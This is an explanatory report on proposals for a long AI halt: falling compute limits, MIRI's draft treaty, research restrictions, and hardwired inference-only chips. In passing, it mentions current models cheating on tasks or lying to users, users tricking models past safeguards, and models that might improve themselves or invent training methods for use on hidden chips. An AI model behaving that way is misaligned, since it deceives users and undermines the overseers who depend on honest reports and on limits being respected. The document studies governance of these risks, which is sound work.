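# Lowering compute limits and restricting algorithmic research during a long halt on AI

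## Why a long halt on AI would need a falling compute limit

An AI halt is an agreed stop to the training of more capable general-purpose AI systems, lasting years or decades. Several proposals for a halt rely on a compute limit, a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so a limit that prevents the training of dangerous models this year may not prevent it a few years from now. Some proposals therefore lower the limit over time, some ban the research that would make it less effective, and some do both. No government has adopted either measure.

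One of the most detailed proposals for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its staff argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead.

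### Training, FLOP and the three inputs to progress

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. The numbers start out random. During training, the computer takes a piece of data, such as a passage of text, measures how badly the model predicted the next word, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and the model's behaviour results from these adjustments rather than from instructions written by hand.

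Each step is ordinary arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP in a training run is its training compute. For language models, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of word-pieces in the training data)

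Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word-piece, about two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion word-pieces therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations (FLOP) in total. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second in a standard number format. At that speed, one H100 would need about 200 years for the training run, so developers use thousands of them at once.

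The three inputs to AI progress are compute, algorithms and data. Algorithms here include the design of the network, the procedure for adjusting its parameters and the way engineers split the work among chips. The quality of data matters as well as the quantity, and developers put a lot of effort into filtering it and generating new training text with existing models. Developers can get a better model by buying more compute, but better methods or cleaner data can also let them reach the same capability with fewer operations. This reduction is called algorithmic progress, a term that usually covers improvements in data too because they also reduce the compute needed.

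### Why governments would limit compute at all

Limiting dangerous capabilities directly would make more sense, and Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer it, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing the model after training comes too late for people worried about such capabilities, because the finished model is a file that can be copied. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, adds that no one can prove to a rival government that every copy of a model is gone.

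So governments would have to control the inputs, which are algorithms, data and chips. Algorithms and data are hard to control because an algorithm is an idea and a dataset is a file. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and expensive. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. A small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. If inspectors know how many chips a site has, how fast they are and how long they have been running, they can calculate the largest training run that could have taken place there.

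Compute is only a proxy for a model's ability. Two training runs that use the same amount of compute can produce models of quite different ability, depending on their methods and data.

### How a fixed limit weakens

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 9 units of compute to reach today, a treaty bans any run above 2 units, and algorithmic progress cuts the requirement by two-thirds each year.

| | Compute needed for the capability | Fixed limit | Limit that falls threefold a year |
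|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| After one year | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| After two years | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |

Under the fixed limit, a developer can lawfully train the dangerous model by the end of the second year without buying more chips. To keep the original margin, the limit must fall as fast as the compute needed to train the model. A limit that starts at L must be L / 3^t after t years.

Scher and colleagues use a figure of threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency per year, the bottom of the range of estimates that Barnett cites, which runs up to sixtyfold. Even at that rate, a fixed compute limit quickly loses its safety margin. The MIRI draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. The limit is that low partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. After one year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3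 within the limit. After two years, a training run at the limit would be equivalent to one using 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the original efficiency.

Barnett describes two ways in which this makes a compute threshold ineffective. First, dangerous training in monitored data centres falls below the legal limit, and governments can respond by lowering the limit. Second, small unmonitored clusters of chips become powerful enough to train a dangerous model, and lowering the limit does little about clusters that inspectors don't know exist. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, which they calculate would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. If better methods cut the requirement ninefold, the same sixteen chips could get an equivalent result in about 81 days. Governments would then have to find and monitor smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues already expect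 finding clusters to become quite difficult below about a hundred chips.

Algorithmic progress matters more the longer the halt lasts. If progress is threefold a year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of about 1.7 over six months, and a fixed limit with a modest buffer would probably still be adequate. Over ten years the factor is about 59,000. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10^19, which a single H100 at half its peak speed could perform in under ten hours. Nobody knows whether the trend could continue for that long, and a halt might well slow it. If it did continue, Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

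Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on its own cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of progress at the usual rate. A timetable of yearly reductions in the limit would not have allowed for that jump. This is a large part of why they want to restrict research as well as lower the limit. Barnett thinks governments would likely need some research restrictions for any halt longer than a few months.

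### Why some proposals need decades

Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades because they doubt that anyone will soon solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the aims people intend for it. They point out that users can still trick current models into producing outputs that developers tried to block, and that models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. They argue that harder versions of the problem are likely to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they would plan for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could always end a long halt early. They would also want years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration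 of power. One objection is that a short pause might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough at the work, or trustworthy enough to be given it. Experts disagree widely about all of this, and someone who expects alignment to take a few years of engineering has much less reason to want a limit that keeps falling.

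Some advocates of a halt, including MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, also want time to enhance human intelligence, because they suspect that today's researchers may be unable to solve alignment at all and hope that smarter people could. If the enhancement has to happen before birth, scientists would need some years to develop the technique, the children would need about 25 to 30 years to grow up and become researchers, and their research would take further years. The total is roughly 30 to 50 years, though a method that worked on adults would shorten it.

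### Where the idea of a moving ceiling came from

The idea of a falling compute limit goes back to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article Yudkowsky (2023) wrote for TIME magazine in March of that year. A week earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs and a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. Governments would lower the limit over the following years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms. He didn't specify the limit or how fast it should fall. He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large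 training runs.

MIRI's later drafts give specific thresholds and a procedure for changing them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let the head of a new international agency change the thresholds immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it. The agency's head could also change which research is restricted. Scher and colleagues keep a similar procedure. They would also have inspectors monitor medium-sized training runs, partly to learn how fast algorithms are improving despite the ban, so that the limit can be lowered accordingly.

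### Where things stand in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no treaty limits training compute or AI research. AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily paused some of their own training during the year, but they can resume when they choose.

In September, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American name for the dialogue, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is a little misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to statements reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models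 before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement does not restrict AI training. On the same day, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A binding compute limit would be hard to reconcile with that position. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

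### The four main positions

People who disagree about how to handle algorithmic progress during a halt mostly hold one of four positions:

- MIRI's researchers would lower the compute limit as algorithms improve and ban, by treaty, the research that would undermine it.
- Others would control chips but leave researchers free to study and publish what they like.
- Supporters of a shorter pause would keep research open to inspection, with inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres much as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes.
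- Opponents of research limits would not restrict AI research at all.

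## The case for lowering the limit and banning some research by treaty

MIRI's researchers hold that a halt must restrict both computing power and research, because developers could keep making progress through either one if it were left unrestricted. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to apply worldwide, since a superintelligence built in any country would endanger people everywhere. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher objected that plans for American companies to race ahead of China leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

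Scher and colleagues set out the limits on training in Articles II to V of their draft agreement. They describe the numbers as best guesses, which experts would have to study and revise before any government signed.

### The limits on training

The draft bans training new models above a Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and requires developers to get permission above a Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, meaning any further training after a model's initial training, such as practice on maths problems or on following instructions.

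| Compute used | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Approval and inspection | Approval and inspection |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and inspection | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The post-training limit is mainly meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't get those copies back, so Scher and colleagues accept that people would keep using them. The limit would only stop developers from spending large amounts of compute to make these models more capable.

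A developer who wanted to train a model between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report the run beforehand, hand over the training code, give officials supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then each have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or require changes. Officials could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if they found worrying capabilities. They could also exempt work they consider safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

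The inspectors would also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. They would only have to notice that a method isn't on the list, whereas a list of banned techniques would require them to recognise a dangerous new method. Scher and colleagues add that an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that someone had been doing restricted research. The disadvantage is that developers would need permission even for harmless improvements.

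Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 FLOP for the Monitored Threshold because models trained with that much compute have seemed harmless so far. The Strict Threshold would have outlawed models such as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. It made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

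### The limit on unmonitored chips

A limit on training compute is hard to enforce if developers can train models in secret. The draft therefore requires every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s to be in a facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them where necessary, and would then update a register of them at least every 90 days. Companies would keep ownership of their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a larger site and use them over the internet.

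Developers could try to evade this by splitting a large cluster into several small ones, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same building, have fast connections between them or work on a task together. It also caps the total memory of an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in sixteen H100s, to make it harder to spread one training run across many sites.

The threshold of sixteen chips fits the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but training a prohibited model would be much less practical. Scher and colleagues think officials might later need to lower the threshold to eight.

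### How officials would lower a limit

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China as members, would set policy. The Coalition Technical Body would do the technical work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints. They would lower a limit as follows:

1. Technical staff test models that developers have declared and trained within the limits. This tells them what capabilities a given amount of compute can produce. They also watch for new ways of getting more out of older models, such as better prompts.
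2. If the same amount of compute now produces more capable models, the Director-General proposes a lower limit.
3. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can lower the limit immediately, for thirty days.
4. To keep the lower limit after that, the Council must approve it, which means that both the United States and China must agree.

Suppose staff test a new model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and find it as capable as models that took 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began. Training has become about three times as efficient, so the Director-General cuts the Strict Threshold to about 3 × 10^23. The threshold returns to 10^24 after thirty days unless both governments have accepted the cut. The same procedure applies to the size limit for unmonitored clusters and to the boundaries of restricted research.

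The tests would probably miss some of the most important progress. Developers would be allowed to use only whitelisted techniques in monitored runs, so a new technique would show up in the tests only if officials had approved it or someone had hidden it from the inspectors. A secret laboratory with a much better method would have no reason to submit a model. The tests could show that developers were getting better results from approved methods, but officials would have to learn about other discoveries from whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and researchers who report their findings. Scher and colleagues claim only that monitoring would keep officials "(somewhat) up to date".

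### What happens if one country uses its veto

The veto is a bigger problem because it lets either country block a lasting reduction. Scher and colleagues defend the requirement for consensus because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. But a government might veto a reduction because it doubts the evidence, because its companies would lose work that is currently legal, or because it has a secret project that benefits from the higher limit. The Director-General could perhaps order the same emergency cut again every thirty days, which the draft neither permits nor forbids. This probably wouldn't work for long, since either country can veto the technical body's decisions.

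The effect of a veto would depend on which limit was at stake. Inspectors could get round a veto on lowering the Strict Threshold. If China vetoed a cut to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, American inspectors could still refuse to approve any run above that amount, including runs in China. Chinese inspectors could do the same if the United States used its veto. Either country could in effect lower the ceiling on declared training, to as little as 10^22 FLOP, by refusing every run above the level it chose. This would cause a lot of friction, and each country might start blocking the other's harmless projects in retaliation.

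Developers don't need approval for training runs below the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. If training became three times as efficient each year and the Council never agreed to lower the threshold, a developer could match one of today's 10^24 FLOP models after a little over four years without telling anyone. The run would take about a week on sixteen H100s. A veto on lowering the threshold would therefore do the most harm by leaving runs like this one unmonitored, since governments have the least information about them.

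A country that couldn't get a necessary reduction could leave the agreement. But it would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, give up or permanently disable its own large clusters, so threatening to leave would be a poor way to put pressure on the other country. One remedy would be to reverse the default, so that an emergency cut stayed in force unless both countries voted to cancel it. But this would give the Director-General a great deal of power over the two governments, which they may be unwilling to grant.

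### Why they would restrict research as well

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that continued research would eventually make the limits ineffective, even if both governments always agreed to lower them on time.

Lowering the compute limit can keep up with steady algorithmic progress for some years, but not once ordinary consumer computers are powerful enough to train a dangerous model.

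Sudden progress is another risk. Steady improvement gives officials plenty of warning that the agreement is becoming unstable, whereas a discovery on the scale of the transformer could give them almost none. Scher and colleagues are particularly worried about discoveries that make much better use of post-training or inference. A developer might be able to apply one to an existing model without a large training run. They also point out that people learn from far less data than current models need, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist, though it doesn't show that anyone is close to finding them.

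Governments could prepare for a sudden advance by setting the limits lower from the start. A limit ten times lower would absorb another advance as large as the transformer. But it would also prohibit more training that is harmless, and the next large advance might use up the remaining margin.

The remaining reason is that researchers might succeed with a different approach to AI. Almost all of today's leading systems use deep learning, which trains a large network by adjusting its parameters. Alternatives include copying the structure of the brain and writing explicit rules for reasoning. Scher and colleagues think other approaches would probably need much less compute, in which case a compute limit would do little to stop them. Of their reasons, this is the one that a lower limit does least to address. It is also the most speculative, because nobody knows whether any of these approaches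 will work or what hardware they would need.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They present their claim primarily as a description of what it would take to prevent superintelligence, and someone who doesn't share their view of the danger has little reason to accept the restrictions. They hope the rules, set out in Article VIII, would have negligible effects outside AI, but concede that the rules may have to be fairly broad within the field.

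### What governments could not undo later

Barnett, who is also an author of the draft agreement, considers what happens if governments wait. *The Closing Window* lists fifteen developments that could make it difficult or impossible to restrain AI and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. These are some of them:

| How reversible | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI; the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
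| Difficult to reverse | The spread of untracked chips; training across many small sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI |
| Reversible | AI companies' political influence; governments' refusal to allow inspections; weak enforcement |

Once researchers publish a better training method, other people can copy it and use it indefinitely, whereas police can seize a smuggled chip and a government that refuses inspections may change its mind. Supporters of research restrictions therefore have a reason to act early, since a later ban could only prevent new discoveries.

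Barnett argues that governments would likely need to restrict some research if a halt lasted more than a few months. He bases this largely on estimates of how fast algorithms have improved. Companies made those improvements while building much larger computers, and progress might be slower without such computers. Barnett doesn't estimate how much slower, and he leaves open which research governments should restrict. He makes a good case that unrestricted research would be a problem during a long halt, but he doesn't establish that the problem would become serious within months.

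He also argues that the research restrictions could become much less effective if AI systems can do AI research, because stopping human researchers would no longer be enough. Governments would have to monitor inference as well, since running such a model could produce better algorithms. The draft agreement lets people keep running existing models partly because, as of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models didn't obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence. By 2026, Barnett counted the race among companies to automate AI research as one of the trends closing the window. If companies succeed before a halt begins, the draft's limits on training won't be enough.

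Despite this, none of Barnett's recommendations for the present would restrict research. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how people use chips, and follow what AI systems can do. He also wants governments to talk to each other, especially the United States and China. He chose measures with relatively small downsides today that would make a halt possible later. The drawback is that algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, which he considers almost impossible to reverse.

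### When the halt would end

The draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that governments might require before they lift the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, going back years, of successfully solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree about which methods would work for a superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls against the misuse and spread of advanced AI.
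- Any further development takes place in a cautious project under global monitoring.

Leaders could add requirements about AI's social effects, such as mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues describe the details as open to debate and don't specify how long the record of success must be or who would judge it. The Council can amend the agreement only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place even if the other wanted to end it.

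It may also be hard to satisfy the conditions during the halt. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear in far more capable systems, which the agreement would prevent anyone from building. Researchers could succeed repeatedly with weaker systems, but moving to stronger ones would still carry some risk. This is presumably why the conditions include a monitored project that develops AI slowly, since meeting the other conditions wouldn't by itself make it safe for everyone to resume.

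Events might also force a decision before researchers are ready. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to weigh the danger of keeping the agreement against the danger of abandoning it and building superintelligence themselves.

### How other treaty drafts differ

The draft treaty that MIRI wrote to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets the same limits on training compute but lets a different body change them. Its Executive Council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. If they couldn't reach a consensus on a lower limit within 24 hours, they would decide by majority vote. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to make an emergency reduction permanent, even if the United States and China objected. This removes the problem of the veto, but the two countries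 that lead in AI would have to accept that others could outvote them. Scher and colleagues consider an agreement unworkable without both countries.

Other rules on training are looser in the book's treaty. It has no whitelist of techniques, and a developer may train a medium-sized model if the international agency neither answers its request nor asks for more time within thirty days. The limit on unmonitored clusters is also sixteen H100-equivalents, but the treaty has no separate cap on memory. MIRI notes that sixteen is twice the number the book describes as clearly safe.

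The book's treaty would restrict more research than Scher and colleagues would. It would cover all research into approaches to AI other than machine learning, the broad family of methods that includes deep learning. It would also cover any improvement to the methods behind the most advanced models that makes AI more capable or more efficient to develop or use. Scher and colleagues would restrict only research that materially advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. They explicitly permit work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities.

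ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence, published a plan called *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan is meant to deal with the risk of extinction for at least twenty years, whereas MIRI's drafts have no end date. Its safety conditions limit what AI systems can do. For example, no AI may improve other AIs or reach a superhuman level at general tasks. MIRI's researchers would restrict research whether people or AI systems do it. Officials enforcing ControlAI's condition on general ability would need something they could measure before training, which is why MIRI's drafts limit compute instead.

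Another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also sets a compute limit, which it calls the Danger Threshold. It includes a legal definition of algorithmic improvement, covering advances that reduce the computing resources, data or time needed to develop AI.

Some proposals would allow training above their compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of recent treaty proposals, recommends a threshold above which developers would have to accept rigorous oversight. Governments would still need to lower that threshold as algorithms improved, to cover equally capable models, but developers could continue to train more capable ones if they met the oversight requirements.

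## The case for controlling chips and leaving research free

Some supporters of a halt think governments could prevent dangerous training by controlling hardware alone. A better algorithm is of little use to a developer without suitable chips. If governments could make those chips scarce enough, they wouldn't have to decide which ideas are too dangerous to study or publish.

A recent proposal, the "hardwired pause", would do this by changing which chips factories make. More than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published it as a working paper in early October 2026, according to *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus interview with two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The two also summarised the paper in an article with the economist Barry Eichengreen,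 which Mint published in English and which appeared in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*.

Under the plan, governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. As these became available, governments would phase out the older chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. The public could keep using AI throughout. According to the Mint article, countries could also keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", for research that scientists declare and carry out openly.

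The article neither proposes limits on research nor argues against them. Researchers could presumably still invent and publish a better training method, but testing it on a large scale would be harder because they would need access to a preserve. This may not restrict research much, since, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), research needs relatively few chips.

### Why an inference-only chip can't train a model

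Inference requires only the prediction step of training, which is about a third of the arithmetic, and never changes the model's parameters. The designer of an inference-only chip can therefore leave out much of what training needs, such as the memory that holds intermediate results until the computer has calculated the corrections to the parameters.

The strictest design is a hardwired chip, in which the model's weights are a permanent part of the circuit. An ordinary AI chip reads weights from memory, so it can use any weights its owner loads. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) describes a hardwired design in which each weight is a fixed chain of logic gates and the chip has no memory for weights. Training is impossible on such a chip because its weights can't be overwritten, and using different weights would require manufacturing a different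 chip.

At least one company, Taalas, has built a chip like this. Its HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, at nearly 17,000 word-pieces per second, compared with hundreds on ordinary AI chips, according to ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*. AMD acquired Taalas in August 2026, according to a news report cited in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026). The model on the HC1 has only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the chip doesn't show that hardwiring would be practical at the scale the plan needs.

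ETN considers hardwired chips unsuitable for general-purpose AI because models change so quickly and each new one requires a new chip design. A halt would remove much of this disadvantage. Eichengreen and his co-authors expect hardwired chips to become more attractive commercially once companies stop releasing new frontier models every few months. But nobody can repair a hardwired model, so if users discovered how to get dangerous help from one, its operators would have to filter its inputs and outputs or scrap the chips.

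A compromise is a chip that fixes a model's architecture, the pattern of calculations the model performs, but lets owners load new weights. *Exstill* (2026) describes such a chip. Owners could install a safer version of the model, but they could also install an unapproved one with the same architecture if somebody had trained it elsewhere.

| Type of chip | Can the owner change the model? | Can it train a new model? |
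|---|---|---|
| General AI chip, such as the H100 | Yes | Yes |
| Programmable chip specialised for inference | Yes | Sometimes |
| Fixed architecture, loadable weights | Only to one with the same architecture | Not practically, if designed for inference alone |
| Fixed architecture and weights | No | No |

Companies already sell or develop many chips for inference, but these wouldn't necessarily be good enough. Investors value one maker, Etched, at $10.3 billion (Udinmwen, 2026, *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*). OpenAI has developed an inference chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom, and Tom's Hardware (2026) calls it a misconception that the chip is optimised only for OpenAI's own models.

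Some existing inference chips could probably be used for training without much effort, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which cites a blog post describing how this was done with Amazon's Inferentia. Engineers would have to make future inference chips deliberately bad at training, and other people would work hard to get round the limitations. The review rates the feasibility of such chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years.

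### The suppliers that governments would control

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. According to *Building the pause button*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, each machine costs about $200 million and one shipment fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The Dutch government already requires permits to export the machines. ASML buys its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Only a limited number of countries supply refined rare earths, and high-purity quartz comes from a handful of places.

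China has come closest to building its own complete supply chain, Fithian told Nautilus, but it can make only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs components from abroad. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told investors in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. This is good evidence that a chip shortage can hold back a capable developer.

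People also get around controls on chips. According to Transformer, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi model on American chips smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. A worldwide stop to production would leave smugglers with fewer new chips to move, but it would require China to close its production lines too. Fithian thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than getting it to agree to one.

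### What would happen to existing chips

New hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace the hardware already in use (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). For its first few years, a hardwired pause would therefore depend on inspectors finding existing chips and checking how they are used, much like the agreement Scher and colleagues propose.

Fithian thinks most chips would be easy to find because they are expensive and leave paper trails. Companies record the purchases and report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. These records work well for finding chips owned by law-abiding businesses, but they would help much less if a government were hiding chips, which is the case the other side would worry about most.

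Inspectors would also need to stop the registered chips from training. One method would be for governments to allow fast connections only within small, approved groups of chips and slow down all the connections between groups. In a large training run, every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, so the slow connections would leave the run waiting for data most of the time. Each group could still run a model for customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has yet built this restriction into chips.

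A simpler option is a law requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests this as a stopgap until better measures are ready. The disadvantage for a long halt is that the chips could still train models, so a company or government could resume training as soon as it stopped obeying the law.

Continued chip production would make this worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. If one cheats, it can reach the frontier where development paused sooner than it could have at the start, because it has more compute. This supports stopping chip production as well as limiting how people use the chips. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would go further than the hardwired pause in one respect, by banning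 the building of any more AI computing power in the United States, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

### Whether the pause could last a decade

Eichengreen and colleagues claim that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They start from the size of today's training runs. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A significantly larger run would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the owner would have to convince everyone that the chips were doing something else.

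The strongest objection is that better algorithms would make far fewer chips sufficient for a prohibited training run. The authors concede in Mint that this could make cheating easier to hide. *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post summarising a 2026 paper, estimates that governments could enforce a pause as long as a prohibited training run needed more computing power than roughly 10,000 H100 chips provide. The threshold may be higher if people actively hide their chips.

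Suppose a training run on the scale of Astra's takes 100,000 H100-equivalents, and efficiency triples every year as in MIRI's calculations. The requirement would drop below 10,000 in a little over two years, or a little over four if the dangerous model takes ten times as much compute as Astra. Even that larger requirement would stay above 10,000 for a decade only if efficiency improved by no more than about 58% a year. The chips that trained Astra are probably faster than H100s, but if they were twice as fast, this would add only about eight months at the threefold rate. An evader could also use fewer chips and train for longer.

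Supporters can reply that removing training chips leaves a wider safety margin than legally capping their use. A country that decides to cheat still has all its chips under a cap, but after a phase-out it has only those that inspectors missed and any it can seize from a scientific preserve. A country that started with a million training-capable chips and hid 1% of them would have 10,000 left. Its researchers would have to make training a hundred times more efficient for those chips to do what the original million could have done in the same time.

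The time that this buys depends on the rate of algorithmic progress:

| Share of training chips removed | Time gained if efficiency triples each year | Time gained if efficiency improves 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| 99.9% | 6.3 years | 17 years |

So the reply is right, but the extra margin is temporary. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, governments would have to remove another 90% of the remaining chips about every two years to maintain the margin. It could plausibly last a decade if the phase-out is nearly complete and progress slows considerably. Progress might slow because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but the plan leaves them free to keep looking for better methods.

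Governments could also make the number of permitted chips depend on current algorithms. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes basing this limit on breakout time, the time a skilled team would need to build a prohibited AI. Under a hardwired pause, officials would estimate what the remaining training chips could do with the best known methods, and remove more chips when the breakout time became too short. The limit would still fall, but it would apply to the stock of hardware rather than the size of each training run, and the scientific preserves would have to shrink along with that stock.

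### Progress without new training

A hardwired pause would let people run approved models as much as they liked, and fast inference chips would make this cheaper. This could be a problem because extra inference can make a model more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that models trained with less compute can reach frontier-level performance without further training if they reason for longer, make many attempts at a problem or work with software that lets them carry out long tasks.

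Holliday answers that inference-only chips would at least prevent AI systems from improving themselves by training successors, just as they would prevent people from training them. The chips could also be designed to run only models that had passed safety tests. But an approved model might still invent better training algorithms, which someone could use on hidden chips. Governments could approve only models that are unable or unwilling to do AI research. However, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, there are serious reliability problems with the available methods for removing that ability, for training models to refuse, and for testing whether models have the ability. This precaution would also restrict research, though only research by machines.

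### Whether the United States and China would agree

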